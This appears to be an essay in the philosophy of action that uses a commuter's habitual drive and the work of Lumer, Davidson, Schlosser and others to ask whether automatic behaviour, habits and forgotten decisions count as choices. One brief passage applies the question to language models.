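# Unconscious goals, habits and forgotten decisions: whether automatic behaviour counts as choice

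## What is being asked: choices, habits and unconscious goals

Automatic behaviour starts and runs without a conscious decision at the time, although the person could control it at will. Walking, typing and driving a familiar road are the usual examples. Psychologists study how such behaviour comes about and how much of daily life it makes up. Philosophers of action ask whether someone behaving this way is choosing at all, and moral and legal responsibility depends partly on the answer. Habits make the question harder, because a habit often starts with a real decision and continues after the person has forgotten making it.

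When she started her job, a commuter compared two routes to work, one over a toll bridge and one through the town centre, and picked the bridge because it saved her ten minutes. Years later, she has forgotten making the comparison. This morning she drove over the bridge while planning a meeting in her head. Did she choose the bridge this morning?

### What the commuter may be unaware of

To call her behaviour "unconscious" could mean at least five different things.

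The sight of a certain junction sets off her turn towards the bridge, perhaps without her noticing the junction. Some laboratory evidence suggests this is possible. Lumer (2017), in *Automatic Actions*, describes the Fehrer-Raab effect, in which experimenters flash a black disc on a screen and mask it so quickly with a longer-lasting ring that people report seeing only the ring. When asked to press a button as soon as they see the signal, people press it about 160 to 165 milliseconds after the disc appears, however long the ring takes to follow, so they are responding to the disc even though they don't report seeing it.

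She may also be unaware of the goal, since nothing on an ordinary drive makes her think about getting to work on time. Or she may be unaware of the weighing, meaning how much each consideration influences which option she takes. Perhaps ten minutes still matters more to her than the toll, though she never thinks it over. Newell and Shanks (2014) point out in *Unconscious influences on decision making* that a doctor can similarly know which features of a mammogram led to the diagnosis but be mistaken about how they combined. And she may be unaware of the action itself and reach her desk with no memory of crossing the bridge, although she may have noticed the crossing at the time and then forgotten it.

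The commuter chose her route years ago and has since forgotten the decision. Newell and Shanks give a good example of a forgotten cause. Your mother told you as a child that spinach is a good source of iron, so you now believe that spinach is healthy and order it in a restaurant. You have forgotten her advice, but you can still justify the order by your present belief, and Newell and Shanks think it plainly wrong to say that something unconscious influenced you. The commuter may likewise have a present reason, and tell a passenger who asks that the bridge is quicker. Or she may only be able to say that she always goes that way. She could have forgotten the decision either way, but the case for calling her drive a choice looks much stronger if she can give a reason for it.

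Chartrand (2005), in *The Role of Conscious Awareness in Consumer Behavior*, asked researchers to specify whether they think people are unaware of the trigger, the automatic process or its outcome. This is sensible advice for research on other kinds of behaviour too.

### Choice, intention, goal and habit

To choose is to settle which of several available options to take. This definition leaves open whether the settling has to be conscious, because that is the point in dispute. Newell and Shanks define decision making in a similarly neutral way, as the mental processing that leads to the selection of one action among several, but they count only whole individuals as making decisions, not neurons or brain networks.

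An intention is a state that commits an agent to an action. Mele (2005), in *Intention*, explains this commitment as being settled on a course of action. In his example, Ed has been insulted and wants to retaliate more than he wants to refrain. He even expects to retaliate, but he has moral qualms and is still deliberating, so he does not yet intend to. Some intentions are proximal, about acting now, and others are distal, about acting later, as when Ann decides on Tuesday to attend a meeting on Friday.

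Mele holds that deciding is a momentary mental act of forming an intention, and that people can have an intention without performing that act. For example, he unlocks his office door each morning out of habit. He intends to unlock it but doesn't need to decide to, though he might have stopped and made a decision if he had heard a fight inside. If Mele is right, the commuter can intend to cross the bridge this morning without having decided this morning to cross it. This leaves open whether an intention that arises without her forming it settles anything in the sense that choice requires.

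In Donald Davidson's view, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an intentional action is something a person does on purpose under at least one description of it. The commuter's drive may be intentional as "going to work" and unintentional as "wearing out the tyres". Intending to do something and doing it intentionally can also occur separately, and the encyclopedia's *Intention* (2009) gives an example of each. A man whose job is to pump water into a house keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. He poisons the inhabitants intentionally, though he never intended to harm them. Someone else intends to skip breakfast, then skips it because she forgot about it, so she does what she intended without doing it intentionally. Similarly, a habit may match a person's intention without the intention having produced the behaviour.

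A goal is a mental representation of an outcome that steers behaviour towards that outcome. Papies and Aarts, in *Automatic self-regulation*, add that a signal of positive feeling provides the motivation by marking the outcome as worth having. Psychologists use the word in different ways, and Schlosser, in *Dual-system theory and the role of consciousness in intentional action*, compares two standard definitions. The first treats a goal as a representation of a desired state, which is roughly what philosophers call a desire. The second treats it as a representation of something the organism is committed to approaching or avoiding, which is closer to an intention. People desire many things they are not settled on pursuing, so when experimenters report that they have activated a goal without someone's knowledge, it is fair to ask which they mean.

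A habit is a tendency, learned through repetition, to respond to a familiar situation in the same way. The disagreement about habits is over whether a goal still drives the response. Papies and Aarts treat habits as goal-directed behaviours that cues in the surroundings can trigger. For example, a person who needs to get to work reaches for the car keys without deliberating. Lumer follows the psychologists Wood and Neal, who hold that the situation triggers the response directly, with no goal in between. The dispute is partly empirical. Behaviour that is goal-directed in the strict sense changes when the value of its outcome changes or when the action stops producing that outcome, and experimenters can arrange either condition.

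Habits can work against intentions. Lumer mentions a city bus driver who, driving his own car on his usual route, pulls over at a bus stop. He did not intend to stop there, and it would be odd to say that he chose to. Such slips are rare, but Papies and Aarts report a more general pattern from studies of everyday behaviour: intentions predict what people do when their habits are weak, but not when they perform the behaviour often and in a stable setting.

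### What makes behaviour automatic

Lumer offers a working definition of automatic behaviour with five conditions:

1. The behaviour is of a kind that people can, in principle, directly control at will.
2. The triggering is unconscious.
3. The behaviour comes about more or less reliably.
4. No proximal intention initiates it.
5. The person does not consciously control it while it runs.

The commuter's turn at the junction fits. It meets the second condition even if she sees the junction clearly, because only the step from seeing to turning has to be unconscious.

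Reflexes fail the first condition. If a sound is repeatedly followed by a puff of air to the eye, a person starts to blink at the sound alone. That blink is learned and reliable, like a habit, but the original blink was never a consciously controlled action, and Lumer holds that a new trigger does not make it one. He leaves such cases out because their physiology alone keeps people from confusing them with actions, so they raise no puzzle about agency. The boundary between reflexes and actions is not entirely clear, since people can stop themselves from pulling a hand away from something hot. Lumer therefore classes pulling away as automatic behaviour and holding still as an action.

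Breathing meets all five conditions, since anyone can change the rate and depth of their breathing at will. But routine breathing does not stem from any intention, recent or distant, and Lumer concludes that it is not an action and that nobody is responsible for it. So meeting the definition does not make behaviour an action, let alone a choice. If the drive to work differs from breathing, its automaticity cannot explain why, and Lumer looks instead for an intention somewhere in the drive's history.

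Lumer also distinguishes automatic behaviour from automatic processes. Even the most deliberate action involves many automatic processes, because nobody thinks about which signals to send to which muscles. He compares the conscious agent to the head of a large company, who does not know every operation its workers carry out. Agency depends on whether a conscious intention or an unconscious process controls the action at the highest level.

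Psychologists often use "automatic" more loosely, for a cluster of features that need not occur together. Bargh and Chartrand (1999), in *The Unbearable Automaticity of Being*, list four features of a conscious mental act: people are aware of it, they intend it, it takes effort, and they can stop it. Automatic processes all lack at least one of these features, but they need have nothing else in common. A skilled typist starts typing on purpose, though the typing no longer takes effort. The early processing of sights and sounds is also effortless, but it needs no intention and often goes unnoticed. The commuter drives without effort and perhaps without much awareness, yet she could still turn back at any moment. Showing that a process lacks one of the four features is therefore only weak evidence about whether it lacks the others.

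That is a problem for the simplest version of dual-process theory, the family of theories that divides mental processes into two types. "System 1" is usually described as fast, effortless, automatic and unconscious, and "System 2" as slow, deliberate, controlled and conscious, though the two are not separate parts of the brain. Schlosser reports that Evans and Stanovich now treat most of these contrasts as correlates only. They define System 1 processes by their autonomy, meaning that a stimulus triggers the response without System 2 taking part. System 2 processes are those that rely heavily on working memory, which people use to keep several representations separate while they reason. On this model, System 1 supplies a default response, which System 2 may override if there is time and the person is motivated to make the effort.

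The commuter takes the bridge by default, and a "bridge closed" sign would engage System 2. The theory does not settle whether taking the bridge is a choice when she could have overridden the default but did not.

### The 5 per cent estimate

Writers on automaticity often repeat a loose estimate that people consciously control only about 5 per cent of their behaviour. Bargh and Chartrand trace it to work by Roy Baumeister and colleagues in the late 1990s on "ego depletion", the idea that acts of self-control draw on a limited resource. In those experiments, people gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles if they had just had to eat radishes when chocolates were available, or had just chosen between two options. The researchers reasoned that if even minor acts of self-control use up the resource, such acts can occur only rarely in a day. But experiments of this kind do not count how many of a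 day's actions people control consciously, so they cannot show that the figure is 5 per cent rather than 2 or 20. Bargh and Chartrand write that Baumeister's group "concluded" the figure, but Schlosser's word, "estimated", is more accurate.

Bargh elsewhere put the automatic share of people's moment-to-moment psychological reactions at 99.44 per cent. Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs (2011), in *Do Conscious Thoughts Cause Behavior?*, quote that number as the only precise one that any sceptic about consciousness had been bold enough to give. They concluded that almost every human behaviour plausibly comes from a mixture of conscious and unconscious processing. If so, it is unclear what dividing behaviours into 5 and 95 per cent would measure.

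A more recent study, *How habitual is everyday life?*, did collect counts. Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked 105 people in the UK and Australia, six times a day for a week, what they were doing, how far habit had started it, how far habit was carrying it out, and whether they intended it. Habit had started 65 per cent of the behaviours and was carrying out 88 per cent, and 76 per cent were in line with the person's intentions. The title of the University of Surrey's press release, *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025), opposes habit to choice, which presupposes that behaviours triggered by habit are not choices even when they are intended. The university also reports that 46 per cent of behaviours were both triggered by habit and in line with intention, which is about seven in ten of the habit-triggered ones.

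The figures do not show that they were, either, because behaviour can be in line with an intention without being guided by it, as the skipped breakfast shows. The data are also self-reports. In *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, Mazar and Wood (2022) studied 809 adults' helping behaviour and 112 students' coffee drinking, and found a substantial gap between what people thought was driving their behaviour and what was actually driving it.

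### Three candidate tests of choice

What would have to be true of this morning's drive for it to count as a choice? There are three main candidates.

One is a value test, which checks whether the selection among options responds to how good they are. Suppose roadworks make the bridge slower than the town centre. If the commuter switches, her driving is still selecting between routes. If she keeps paying the toll for months, it looks more like a leftover from an earlier choice. The test's main attraction is that an observer can apply it without knowing anything about her inner life. But it needs a time limit, because a habit that gives way after three weeks of traffic jams does respond to value, only slowly. It may also count too many things as choices. Newell and Shanks deny that neurons make decisions, which suggests that they think a choice requires somebody to do the selecting.

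The intention test is whether an intention guides the behaviour. On the standard view in philosophy, as Schlosser describes it, the person need not be thinking of the intention at the time. It is enough that the intention is consciously accessible, so that she could say what it was if asked. Much habitual behaviour passes this test, perhaps rightly. But when she is asked, she may give an answer she has only just worked out.

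The access test requires a person to be aware of what she is selecting and on what basis, so researchers need a way to measure awareness. In *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, a reply to critics, Shanks says that the field now generally accepts reportable knowledge as the working definition of awareness. Newell and Shanks set four conditions on asking for such reports. The questions must be reliable, must concern only information relevant to the behaviour, must be asked during it or as soon as possible afterwards, and must give people the best chance of retrieving what they knew. Asking the commuter at dinner whether she noticed the junction would break at least one of these conditions. *The presumption of consciousness* (2014), a commentary on Newell and Shanks's article, objects that they presume decisions to be conscious until someone proves otherwise, without justifying this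 presumption. Awareness is also not sufficient for choice, since a patient can watch her own knee jerk with full attention without choosing to move it.

The tests can give different results for the same drive. The commuter might keep crossing the bridge, lost in thought, after it has become the slower route, and still be able to say that she means to take it. She may well pass the intention test, but she fails the other two.

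A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use it to answer questions and carry out tasks. The question of choice arises for such artificial systems because they select among options, sometimes in ways that track the options' value, but nobody has established whether they are aware of anything. If the value test alone is enough to make the commuter's absent-minded crossing a choice, then a lack of awareness is not a reason to deny that a language model chooses.

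## Whether automatic actions are intentional: the philosophical arguments

Most philosophers who ask whether someone like the commuter acts intentionally start from the causal theory of action, which says that an action is behaviour caused in the right way by the agent's own beliefs, desires or intentions. Raising an arm differs from having it jerk upwards in a spasm because the two movements have different causes. Lumer points out that moral, civil and criminal responsibility all rest on this idea. He imagines a fare dodger who slips past the ticket controls every day without thinking. If the man could truthfully say that no intention was involved, many legal systems could not punish him.

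### The causal theory and the trouble with habits

Davidson set out the best-known version in 1963. Applied to the morning when the commuter first took the bridge, it has three steps:

1. She had a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind. In her case, she wanted to take the quicker route.
2. She believed that driving over the bridge was an action of that kind.
3. The attitude and the belief together caused her to drive over the bridge.

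The first two steps show why the drive made sense to her. The third makes this the reason she acted on, rather than just a reason she had. *Mindlessness* (Di Nucci, 2013) gives an example of what happens when the belief is missing. A man goes home to fetch documents, knowing that he will interrupt his partner's rehearsal, and so he interrupts it intentionally. If he hadn't known about the rehearsal, he would still have interrupted it, but unintentionally.

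Later causal theorists put an intention between the reasons and the movement. *Habit and Intention* (Douskos, 2017) describes this intention as containing a plan and as starting, sustaining and guiding the behaviour. Most of these theorists do not require a separate intention for every detail. Someone who decides to tie her shoelaces also pulls the loop tight intentionally, because her decision started the whole process.

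The words "in the right way" are meant to exclude cases like Davidson's climber. He wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement, but he does not let go on purpose. Davidson thought this was because they did not cause it through practical reasoning, and he doubted that anyone could state the missing condition in general terms.

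Habits are a problem because a familiar situation seems to set them off without any of this. Douskos separates two difficulties. The first concerns the small steps inside a routine, such as changing gear on the way to work. A causal theorist can say that the larger intention to drive to work covers them. The second, more serious difficulty concerns how a routine starts. A man gets up on a working day and heads for the bathroom without wondering whether to. If habit alone started him off, no larger intention covers the steps, and a causal theorist would have to conclude that his washing and shaving are not actions.

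### Davidson's reply and accessible intentions

In his essay *Intending* (1978), Davidson allowed that people can act intentionally without first reasoning about what to do. He required only that they have attitudes and beliefs from which they could have reasoned that the action was desirable, had they been aware of them and had the time. The commuter meets this requirement because she wants to be at work on time and believes that the bridge is quicker. She could reason from these to taking the bridge, even though she does not.

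This answers the objection that automatic actions lack deliberation, but not the objection that the agent's reasons don't cause them. The commuter could have an excellent reason for crossing the bridge even if the sight of the junction alone caused her to cross it. Her reason would then be like a man's reason for staying in a room that, unknown to him, is locked.

Others require an intention that the person could bring to mind, which Schlosser describes as the standard view. In Di Nucci's airport example, a passenger mindlessly follows the queue for a flight to London, England. He is not thinking about where the plane is going, but he could say at once if asked. Davidson's traveller boards a plane marked "London" that is bound for London, Ontario, and he could not discover this by searching his memory. The commuter is like Di Nucci's passenger, at least in that she could say where she is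 going.

Douskos discusses the philosopher Randolph Clarke's explanation of how the commuter could have formed an intention this morning without deciding anything. Sam has a policy of shaving every workday, which he adopted to look clean-shaven. When he finishes breakfast, he acquires an intention to shave now, without deliberating and perhaps without being aware of it. The commuter might have a similar policy of taking the bridge, which gives her a new intention each time she gets into the car. If so, her drive is intentional in the full sense. In *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, Kalis and Ometto (2019) ask what justifies assuming that such unnoticed states exist in exactly the cases where the theory needs them.

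### The cyclist who turns towards work

Romdenh-Romluc, in *Force of Habit*, describes setting off by bicycle one Saturday to meet her friend Ernie for a picnic. She starts to daydream and turns left along her usual route to work instead of going straight on. She soon notices and turns back, annoyed with herself. She has intended to meet Ernie all along. If intentions produce actions, it is hard to see which intention produced the left turn.

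She gives two reasons for still calling it an action. If she had knocked over a small child on the way, people would rightly have blamed her. She also had direct control over what she was doing, because she could stop once she noticed, whereas she can control her brother's behaviour only by asking him to do things. She rightly does not regard these reasons as conclusive. Lumer holds people responsible for many omissions, such as failing to help someone in need, and everyone has direct control over their breathing, which he does not count as an action. The causal theorist can also accept that she was acting when she steered left, since she presumably meant to steer, but none of her intentions fits the description "cycling to work".

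Douskos argues from a similar slip, in which a driver sets out for a friend's house and absent-mindedly takes the road to his workplace. If habits worked by producing intentions, as Clarke suggests, the habit would have given him an intention to drive to work, including a plan of the route, and he would be driving there intentionally. Since he isn't, Douskos concludes that something other than an intention moved him. He also finds nothing in the driver that distinguishes this case from his usual drive to work.

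A defender of Clarke could reply that the habit did produce an intention, though an unhelpful one. Douskos answers that intentions have to be consistent with a person's other intentions and beliefs, which is one of the main reasons philosophers distinguish them from desires. The driver might take the turn even though he knows the road is closed. A state that is so insensitive to his other intentions and beliefs is not really an intention.

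This seems right about the slip but less convincing about the ordinary working day. The man driving to work, unlike the man driving to his friend's house, intends to get to work. If he found himself on the wrong road, he would turn round, as the cyclist did. An intention can correct behaviour it did not start, and that may be enough to make the commuter's drive intentional, though the causal theory usually requires more.

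Douskos also argues that once theorists allow automatic intentions, they have no principled way to decide which actions need one. If getting dressed out of habit needs one, so should every finger movement in typing a word. If the finger movements need none because the typist has practised them so thoroughly, the same goes for getting dressed, and in the end for the whole morning routine. The commuter's morning would then be one long act with no internal structure, although she plainly gets into the car in order to get to work.

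Policies do not account for every habit either. Sam may be trying to give up sugar and still reach for it when he makes tea. Douskos thinks he may well be doing so intentionally, but reaching for sugar is certainly not his policy. Sam may also shave his right cheek first every day without ever having noticed, and people do not usually adopt policies about things they have not noticed themselves doing.

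Kalis and Ometto find a further tension in the causal theory. Causal theorists say the climber did not let go intentionally because an agent must reason from the relevant attitudes, or must treat them as reasons. Yet they also say that habits are intentional even when the agent does neither. They need an account of "the right way" for attitudes to cause an action that rules out the climber's letting go but not the commuter's habit.

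### Habits that guide action against belief

Douskos overstates the agreement in writing that almost everyone who has considered slips thinks they are unintentional. Bermúdez and Felletti (2021), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on habitual action, regard slips as intentional but mistaken. They draw on the philosopher Santiago Amaya, who holds that a slip is intentional under a description that the person would have preferred to avoid, such as "driving home along the usual route". The driving is intentional under that description because the driver let habit guide her, although she believed at the time that she was on her way to a friend's house.

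Amaya also has an account of how habits guide behaviour when nothing goes wrong. Someone who intends to have breakfast eats cereal out of habit. She doesn't need to believe that eating cereal is a good way of having breakfast, because the habit connects the intention with its usual means. If the habit developed because it had worked well, that record gives her some reason to rely on it. The commuter likewise intends to get to work and takes the bridge out of habit.

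The idea of allowing a habit to guide behaviour fits the slip less well. A daydreaming driver doesn't allow her habit to guide her the way a passenger allows a driver to pick the route, because she doesn't know it is happening. Part of the disagreement about slips seems to be over how much "intentional" should mean. Slips are intentional if the word means that a person's own habit is guiding the behaviour, but not if it means that she is doing what she means to do.

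Bermúdez and Felletti think that habits threaten only versions of the causal theory that require explicit deliberation or a belief about how to carry out an intention. A causal theorist can do without both. The philosopher Peter Railton, for instance, compares experienced drivers and cooks with fluent speakers, who follow the rules of grammar without thinking about them. On his view, people are sensitive to reasons because they make quick automatic evaluations, which they are aware of only as feelings. Someone about to tell a story senses that the subject is making her listeners uncomfortable, and stops. This is a plausible account of many habits, but it does not explain the cyclist, who was responding out of habit to the road and not to any reason she had for being on it.

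### Explaining an action by the habit itself

Some philosophers explain habitual acts without looking for a mental state behind each one. Pollard (2006), in *Explaining Actions With Habits*, points out that people often explain behaviour by mentioning only a habit. Someone puts the kettle on in the morning through "force of habit", or misses a turning because she carried straight on "out of habit". Such an explanation relates the act to a pattern of behaviour that has become automatic through repetition, without reference to any belief or desire.

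In his earlier thesis, *Habits in action*, Pollard (2002) defines a habitual action as one that the person repeats, performs automatically and is responsible for, because it is under her control. He avoids using "intentional" to mark out actions, since he thinks philosophers have come to understand the word as demanding too much direct involvement from the intellect. He asks instead whether it would make sense to thank or resent the person, an idea he takes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. People may fairly blame a British driver who keeps to the left after leaving the ferry at Calais. They don't resent someone for a nervous tic, and their resentment of a smoker tends to fade when they learn that he has tried patches, gum and hypnosis without success. Pollard thinks what matters is whether the person can do anything about the behaviour.

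The commuter could take the other road on any morning she liked, so Pollard can count her drive as an action without finding an intention behind it, and he can say the same of the cyclist. But repetition and control are not enough to make a movement someone's action. Bermúdez and Felletti report a counterexample from the philosopher Lieke Asma. A patient is in the habit of going to physiotherapy, where the therapist moves her arm up and down. The movement is part of her habit, and she could stop it whenever she wanted, but she is not the one moving her arm.

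Pollard also argues that long-standing habits help to make people who they are. That may be true of a lifelong runner's habit of running, but it is much less plausible for a habit of putting on the left sock first. Habitually taking a route over a toll bridge is probably more like the sock habit.

### Knowing what one is doing

On Asma's view, the patient lacks what the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called practical knowledge. For Anscombe, someone acts intentionally if she knows what she is doing and why, in a way that lets her answer "Why are you doing that?" while she is doing it. Kalis and Ometto use the same idea to explain when people do habitual things for reasons.

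Kalis and Ometto describe four features of a person's knowledge of her own intentional actions. First, she does not get it by observation. If a woman notices that she has been leaning on a doorbell, she has found out that she is ringing it, so she was not ringing it intentionally. Second, she knows that she herself is doing it, not just that somebody is. Third, she usually knows what the action is for. A cook can say that she is grabbing an onion to chop it, and chopping it to make risotto. Fourth, she knows all this throughout the action, without having to think it through beforehand or put it into words in her head.

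Kalis and Ometto's main example is a runner who reaches for her shoes at nine every morning. If asked why, she would say that she is going for a run, so she is reaching for them intentionally. This is true even on a morning when she has forgotten that she injured her knee. They are less sure about the Soviet soldiers who are said to have landed in Cuba on a secret mission and marched off in perfect formation. If the soldiers could not have said that they were marching in formation, or why, they were not doing it for a reason.

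People are often wrong about why they behave as they do, which looks like a serious difficulty for this account. For example, players who catch a falling object say that it is falling at a constant speed when it is accelerating. Kalis and Ometto reply that this is a mistake about physics. The players still know that they are moving to a certain spot to catch the object, and this is all that practical knowledge has to cover. The reply works, but Kalis and Ometto also accept that people cannot be mistaken about the means and ends of their own actions, because what people are doing intentionally depends on what they take themselves to be doing. This makes it hard to tell someone who knew her purpose all along from someone who supplied one when asked.

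The commuter is stopped halfway across the bridge and asked why she is there, and she says that she is going to work. On Kalis and Ometto's account, she is crossing the bridge intentionally if she can say this without looking out of the window to see where she is. If she has to look, she is driving to work intentionally but not crossing the bridge intentionally. Kalis and Ometto can decide this without knowing what caused her to turn at the junction, but a causal theorist cannot.

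### Degrees of automaticity and the case for mindlessness

All of these arguments treat "automatic" as a single condition, although an action can have some of its features without the others. Bermúdez and Felletti add that each feature comes in degrees. A habit can be quite automatic in how it starts but much less so in how it is carried out. People reach for a coffee cup out of habit, yet they adjust their grip and the path of their arm every time. They can also type a familiar password with one hand instead of two.

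One explanation they report comes from the philosophers Elisabeth Pacherie and Myrto Mylopoulos. With practice, people combine simple movements into larger units and keep intentional control of only a few settings, such as speed. The commuter may be doing this. She did not think about turning at the junction, but she would slow down in rain and drive faster if she were late. Her turn can be automatic while an intention still guides other parts of her driving.

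Di Nucci goes further and argues that mindless actions are as intentional, rational and free as any others. He cites experiments by Sian Beilock and colleagues on golfers. Experts putted better with at most three seconds per putt than with unlimited time, and better when counting recorded tones than when attending to their swing. Novices showed the opposite pattern. This is good evidence that attention can spoil a skilled performance, but weaker evidence about intention, since every golfer knew that he or she was trying to hit a target.

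In Di Nucci's more telling example, a fire chief ordered his men out of a burning building moments before the floor collapsed. He realised only later that the fire had been unusually quiet and his ears unusually hot. He knew what he was doing, but not what he was basing it on. His order also looks very much like a choice, because staying and leaving were both open to him and he settled which to do.

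Di Nucci also defends an old man who picks up his umbrella whenever he leaves the house, even in fine weather. Carrying it on a fine day is pointless, but the habit spares him from checking the forecast every day and protects him when the forecast is wrong. This shows that it can be rational to have a habit that sometimes misfires, but not that each exercise of the habit is rational. If roadworks slowed the bridge traffic, the commuter would be paying a toll to arrive late, even though her habit might have served her well over the years.

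### How the habit arose

Lumer keeps the causal theory and looks for the missing intention in the history of the behaviour. An intention can shape how someone will later respond to a situation without triggering the response itself. Whether an automatic behaviour is intentional therefore depends on how the person acquired it, and Lumer examines each mechanism separately.

| Origin of the behaviour | Example | Lumer's verdict |
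|---|---|---|
| An earlier plan to act when a cue appears | Posting a letter on passing the mailbox | Intentional |
| Deliberate practice | A musician's or learner driver's routines | Intentional |
| Repetition under a general intention | Greeting people; drinking tea at a set time | Intentional |
| Repetition as a step within a larger action | Changing gear on a journey | Intentional |
| Separate repetitions with no general intention | Scratching one's head when nervous | Not intentional, though the person may be responsible |
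| An inborn tendency to imitate | Mimicry in early childhood | Not intentional, and nobody is responsible |
| Exposure to related words | Trying harder after reading words about achievement | Undecided |

He treats mimicry in adults as a habit like any other, so its status depends on which kind of habit it is. The one exception among habits is the kind people pick up naturally, by repeating an action without intending to make a practice of it.

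Lumer thinks that doing a thing intentionally a hundred times does not give someone an implicit intention to do it in general. The person may have no idea what the hundred situations had in common, and an intention that exists only in an observer's description cannot cause anything. But she can still be responsible for the habit if she has an effective way of stopping it and a duty to do so. So a reckless driver cannot excuse herself by saying that her driving is automatic, because she should have trained herself to drive more carefully long before the accident.

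The commuter's drive counts as intentional for at least one reason. She sets off each morning intending to go to work, and the turn at the junction is a practised step within that larger action. The drive may also be intentional because she decided years ago that she would always take the bridge. This second reason does not apply if she merely picked the bridge afresh each day until it became automatic. Two commuters could be exactly alike this morning but differ in this history, and it is doubtful that either could say which history was hers.

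### Intentional without being chosen

Suppose that the commuter passes all of these tests. She knows that she is crossing the bridge to get to work, an old intention lies behind the habit, and she would turn round if she found herself heading somewhere else. Her drive is then intentional, but she may not have chosen the bridge this morning. Calling behaviour intentional relates it to the person's aims, whereas a choice has to settle between options. "To get to work" explains why she is crossing the bridge, but not why she is doing that instead of driving through the town centre, because both roads go to work.

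Sam's shaving has the same gap. He knows he is shaving his right cheek and why. But he has never noticed that he always starts on the right, so it would be strange to say he has settled on right over left.

An objection that Bruno Verbeek put to Lumer further separates intentional action from choice. A habit can continue for a while after someone has formed the opposite intention, and Lumer has to call the behaviour intentional if an earlier intention produced the habit. He accepts this, arguing that a person who posts a letter and then regrets it has still sent it intentionally, and that the same is true of an archer who changes her mind while the arrow is in the air. If the commuter decides on Sunday to switch to the town centre route but finds herself on the bridge on Monday, Lumer may be entitled to say that she is crossing it intentionally, but if she has chosen either route for Monday,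 it is the one through the town centre.

The comparison with the arrow also leaves out the ability to change course, which Pollard emphasises. An archer cannot call the arrow back, whereas the commuter could take the other road on any morning. That ability does not show that she chooses the bridge again each day by not turning off, because the cyclist could also have stopped at any moment, and she certainly did not choose to go to work.

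## Whether a forgotten decision still makes a habit a choice

A commuter who crosses the same bridge every morning may not need to choose it again each day, because she chose it once, years ago, and has been carrying out that choice ever since. Forgetting a decision does not usually undo it. Someone who sets up a monthly donation and then forgets about it is still giving money, and most people would say that she chose to. But the bank keeps paying the same sum to the same charity, whereas habits gradually change, and some begin without any decision.

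Philosophers have argued about whether an earlier decision can make present behaviour intentional, or make someone responsible for it. Psychologists have tested a narrower question, whether a choice still affects what people like after they have forgotten making it.

### Behaviour that is intentional because of its history

Schlosser begins with Davidson's example of a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste. Suppose she does it while thinking about something else. Her action still seems intentional, and Schlosser suggests that this is because people assume she could state her intention if asked, and that she has spiced many stews before, at least sometimes with that intention consciously in mind. Without this history the example would be baffling, because people don't spice a stew absent-mindedly the first time they do it.

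He concludes that an action is intentional if a conscious intention starts and guides it, or if it is derivatively intentional. A derivatively intentional action comes from a habit with one of two histories:

- The person formed the habit by doing this type of thing with conscious intent.
- The person picked up the habit in some other way, such as by imitation, and later endorsed it by consciously forming an intention to act like that.

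In either case, she must still be able to bring the intention to mind, and it must be one she would still endorse. This is stricter than the standard view, on which an accessible intention is enough. Schlosser also wants her to have consciously formed it at some point.

He works through five versions of a case in which a person meets a member of some social group, and the meeting activates a stereotype that affects her behaviour, for example by making her rude.

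| What she is aware of | How the rudeness comes about | Schlosser's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The stereotype and her own deliberation | She thinks about how to respond and decides | Intentional |
| The stereotype and the goal of being rude | She consciously adopts the goal without deliberating | Intentional |
| Only the stereotype | The goal guides her without her knowing | Depends on her history |
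| Neither | The goal guides her without her knowing | Depends on her history |
| Neither | The stereotype sets off rude behaviour directly, with no goal in between | Depends on her history |

A woman who is rude to members of a group without noticing it may have absorbed the link between the group and rudeness from her culture, without ever knowingly acting on it. If an unconscious goal then guides her, Schlosser says her rudeness is goal-directed but not intentional. If she used to be rude to these people on purpose, and would still stand by it, her rudeness is intentional even when she no longer notices it.

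Schlosser reaches a similar conclusion about a man who turns right at the first junction on his drive to work. On some mornings the man notices the junction coming up and on others he doesn't, but he prepares for the turn either way. Schlosser sees no reason to call one of these turns intentional and not the other.

The commuter has the right kind of history, because she must have crossed the bridge with conscious intent many times before it became a habit. Schlosser requires her to have access to the intention, but not to remember forming it. She meets this requirement if she can say that she means to take the bridge because it is quicker. But if she can say only that she always goes that way, it is doubtful whether she still has an intention to take the bridge, rather than just an intention to get to work.

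Schlosser, unlike Lumer, requires that the person would still endorse the intention behind the habit. Suppose a commuter decides on Sunday to switch routes but finds herself on her usual bridge on Monday. Lumer can still call the crossing intentional, but Schlosser can't, because the commuter no longer endorses the intention behind it. Schlosser's verdict seems more natural, but he leaves open how much she has to know when she endorses the intention. A commuter who hasn't heard about roadworks would happily endorse taking the bridge, but she might change her mind if told.

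For Schlosser, a habitual action can be derivatively intentional even if the person never intended to acquire the habit. It is enough that the commuter crossed the bridge on purpose often enough to form the habit, even if she never compared it with another road. So the action need not derive from a choice. The old decision makes this morning's drive a choice only if it settled which road she would take this morning.

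### Plans that leave the timing to a cue

Some decisions settle what a person will do later. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer called a plan of the form "when X happens, I will do Y" an "implementation intention". Unlike a general resolution such as "I will exercise more", it specifies both the situation and the response. Someone who has only resolved to exercise more still has to notice an opportunity and decide to take it. If she has instead planned to put on her running shoes when the alarm rings, she has already chosen the opportunity and decided to take it, so she can start without deliberating.

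Lumer's example of posting a letter on passing the mailbox is similar. Suppose a man makes this plan on Tuesday. On Thursday he sees a mailbox and posts the letter, but he doesn't remember planning to. He knows what he is doing and why, and he is doing what he decided to do. It would be odd to say that forgetting the plan means he didn't choose to post the letter.

A single plan can do what otherwise takes weeks of repetition, and it can also turn into a habit. *The Problem of Action meets Habitual Processes*, a set of philosophy lecture notes, describes someone who wants to get fitter. He exercises as soon as his alarm rings each day and then gives himself a small reward. With luck, he eventually exercises without having to remember to. His original intention still helps to explain what he does, although it no longer guides him directly.

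In the lecture notes, the man then has a new partner who gets up later than he does. He now cares much more about not waking her than about his workout, but one morning he is dismayed to find himself exercising vigorously anyway. He may remember his original decision, and it led to this behaviour, but he didn't choose to exercise that morning. So remembering the decision behind a habit is not enough to make the behaviour a choice. The mailbox example showed that behaviour can still be a choice when the person forgets the decision along the way.

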